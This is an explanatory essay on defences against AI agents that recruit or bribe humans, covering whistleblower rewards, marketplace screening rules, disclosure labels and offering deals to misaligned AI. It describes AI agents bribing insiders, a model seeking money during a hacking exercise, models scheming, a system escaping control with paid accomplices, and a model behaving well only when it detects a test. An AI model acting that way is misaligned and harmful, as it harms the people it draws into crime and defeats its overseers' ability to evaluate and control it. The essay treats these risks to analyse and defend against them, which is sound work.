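*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court decisions that had increased whistleblower rewards to study the effect of larger payments. The larger rewards led to more lawsuits, and the government chose to join a higher percentage of them. The higher percentage suggests that the extra lawsuits weren't mostly worthless cases filed in the hope of a reward.

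An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), is less reassuring. It found that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that many had no merit. Whistleblowers had first told their employer in only half the cases, and they were less likely to do so at badly governed firms, which were also more likely to retaliate.

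So the reward probably has to come with protection. The whistleblower programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers both. The accounting scholar Heemin Lee studied companies subject to that programme or to state versions of the False Claims Act and found that such laws can help deter fraud, according to a summary by Chicago Booth.

In January 2026, the US Justice Department made its first whistleblower award for an antitrust case, $1 million for information about bid-rigging on a website that auctions used cars. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* explains that these awards can reach 30% of the fine. It also mentions the argument that they could affect how readily companies seek leniency, since a company that keeps quiet now risks being reported by an employee.

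Such schemes would have to change to work against an AI recruiter, because the money usually comes from the offender, and a misaligned system may have no assets that a court could seize. An employer or a government would then have to fund the reward. That needn't be expensive for small bribes, since just over $1,000 would be enough to outweigh the $5,000 offer to the clerk. Some people will report an offer without being paid, like the Tesla employee who reported one of $500,000 that later rose to $1 million, but rewards are meant for people who are less sure.

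#### Coinbase's bounty

Instead of paying the ransom, Coinbase offered a $20 million reward in May 2025 for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. Paying the ransom would have made bribing support agents more profitable for the next gang. The reward gave everyone who knew the attackers a reason to inform on them, and Coinbase would pay only if it worked.

Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive said in December 2025 that a former support agent had been arrested in India. It isn't publicly known whether the reward contributed to the arrest. Even if it did, the arrest came seven months after the announcement, and the person arrested was one of the helpers.

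Since nobody can arrest or convict software, a company offering a bounty against an AI recruiter would have to pay for something else, such as information that leads to the system's servers, accounts or money. The company would also do better to advertise the reward before any attack, so that employees know about it while they are deciding how to respond to the AI's offer.

### Telling workers who is hiring them

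Rewards for reporting don't help if the worker doesn't know there is anything to report. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label clients accurately, show whether a job arrived through the website or software, and warn workers about kinds of tasks that match known abuse.

The law already requires some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote, though it is less clear how far that would cover an agent that hires somebody.

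A label saying "AI" would let people refuse to work for machines, which seems fair even if it doesn't improve security. But it would be a poor warning sign. On RentAHuman, it would have appeared on up to a third of the listings, most of them harmless, and missed the offers to open email accounts and to impersonate someone in job interviews, which both came through the ordinary website. The label also might not deter many people. In the dice experiment, telling participants that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference to how much they lied.

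Warnings about particular tasks may also work only in some cases. When Christin and colleagues paid people to run an unknown program, a Windows security warning had no detectable effect. But those workers faced little legal risk. A notice such as "people who accept jobs like this have gone to prison for money laundering" would inform workers of such a risk, and anyone who accepted the job after reading it would find it harder to claim ignorance. The notice would have to appear rarely, or workers would learn to click through it.

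Another proposal would require clients to pay the worker or formally reject the work before closing a job. Workers clearly deserve this. It would also make every client's promises more believable, including a dishonest client's. That risk seems worth accepting because honest workers benefit every day, but a marketplace that protects workers well needs to screen its clients more carefully.

### Screening the listings

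Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on the 303 listings they had collected. Some rules checked for particular words and others for numbers, such as a low price combined with a large number of places. A listing could break more than one rule.

| What the rule looked for | Listings flagged | Judged abusive | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Signs of shared passwords | 4 | 4 | 0 |
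| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Requests for login codes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Paid following on social media | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of the seven | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Together the rules flagged 52 listings, including all 51 that the researchers had labelled as abusive by hand. At five minutes each, a moderator could read two weeks' worth of flagged listings in under four and a half hours.

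The near-perfect score is much weaker evidence of how the rules would do on new listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after they had finished labelling, which they argue prevents circularity. This order kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but the bigger worry is that the labels may have influenced the rules, because people who have just read 51 abusive listings can easily write rules that fit those 51. A proper test would have set some listings aside, or applied the finished rules to listings from the following month.

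There was also some circularity in the other direction, because the researchers re-examined two borderline listings after the rules caught them and decided they were abusive. Had they decided otherwise, the rules would have had three false alarms instead of one. The researchers also excluded obvious tests and spam from the false-alarm count.

A larger doubt is that the study's six types of abuse don't account for 16 of the listings flagged as abusive. If those were just low-paid jobs with many openings, about a third of the flags were false alarms.

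The rules are also poorly suited to stopping a capable AI recruiter. Two-thirds of the abusive listings broke the rule about many places at a low price, but that rule would never catch a generous offer to one insider. A listing that offers one worker $25 to photograph a doorway, with all messages kept on the site, would probably break none of the seven rules. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful client could reword a request or split a large job into smaller ones, and they call the rules a minimum.

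That minimum still seems worth having, because the test shows that a marketplace could have removed a lot of crude fraud with a few hours' work. The site appeared to have no moderation at the time, and jobs asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their clients wanted. Ordinary bot protection wouldn't have helped, because the software was using the site's own official connections.

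### What developers do

AI developers can act before any offer goes out. They train their models to refuse to help with crimes, and the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid using their models for illegal activity, which would include bribery. A developer that catches a fraudster can close their account.

Refusals are unreliable. GPT-4 usually obeyed instructions to cheat in the dice experiment by Köbis and colleagues. A usage policy binds the user, so it does nothing about an agent that decides by itself to offer a bribe. For that case, Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the software connecting agents to marketplaces could block risky kinds of job until a person approves them. This would work even if the model's training had failed, as long as the agent couldn't bypass the software.

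Knowing how often agents try to pay people for improper help would be useful, but developers have given this little attention in the frameworks they use to decide which dangers to test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracked persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that year set its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to covering this when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

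None of those versions had a threshold for paid recruitment, though the companies revise them often. Manipulation tests might not cover it either, because they measure whether a model can change what people believe or do through conversation, and a clerk may take $5,000 without changing their beliefs.

The known cases don't directly test whether an agent would choose to bribe people, because evaluators had told GPT-4 to hire somebody, and Mythos 5's search for money happened by accident in a hacking exercise. A direct test would give an agent a budget, a goal it couldn't reach honestly, and several simulated employees who would accept bribes of different sizes, then let it decide whether to bribe any of them. The agent should also have an honest way to fail, such as telling the user that the task is impossible. It's a little surprising that such a test isn't standard, since it would be fairly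 cheap to build.

### Offering the AI system a deal

All of these defences make recruitment less attractive to people or less feasible for the system. Some researchers instead want to change what the system stands to gain. As Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains, a developer could offer a misaligned system money, computing power or something else in exchange for working honestly, admitting that it is misaligned or reporting other copies of itself.

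The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that such a system might prefer making a deal to trying to take over. The law professor Peter Salib makes the related point that a system with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively.

The same arithmetic applies to the system as to the clerk. Suppose the system thinks it has a 4% chance of escaping control with the help of paid accomplices, and values escape at 100 units. A deal has to be worth more than 4 units to it. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that people would keep their side, they would have to offer more than 20 units. A deal is therefore most likely to work with a system that is strong enough to have something to trade, too weak to be confident of escaping, and fairly easy to satisfy.

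Deals could also fix the weakness that Abbink and Wu found in rewards for reporting. If an AI system could earn something by turning in the people it had bribed, both sides could report the bribe, and the clerk would have a new reason to distrust the offer. Nobody has tested this with an AI system, and it would deter only clerks who knew about such deals.

There is one relevant experiment on whether a reward changes a model's behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to them. In some versions they added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money made no more difference than an offer to take the objection to Fish, who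 leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so it seems that the chance to object mattered more than the reward.

That leaves developers unsure what to offer. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, argues that it doesn't matter whether AI systems have inner experiences, provided they respond to incentives. A deal made with a model in one conversation also may not bind its other copies, just as one employee's promise doesn't bind a whole company.

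Trust is probably the hardest part. An AI system has at least as much reason to doubt a developer's promise as the clerk had to doubt the system's. Researchers regularly test models in invented situations, and they would have a strong motive to fake a deal to get a confession. Salib also points out that a system that confesses may end up worse off even if the developer keeps its promise, because the developer would then probably modify it or decline to release it.

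Deals could also backfire. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed in the past. A model could take this as a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Players who formed cartels in order to report them created the same problem, but it is worse here because the scheming might succeed before the model confesses.

Lukas Finnveden of Redwood, and Mia Taylor and Max Dalton of Forethought, have proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark genuine offers with a tag they never attach to fake ones, and would compensate models they had deceived for a safety test. Pan adds that developers should avoid training models to refuse deals from trusted people, such as the company's own researchers, since such training could be hard to undo.

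The tag would make real offers easier to believe, but a model that has learned that real offers carry it would have reason to suspect that an offer without it is a test. For example, a simulated office full of bribable clerks wouldn't carry the tag, so a model might behave well there only because it noticed the tag was missing.
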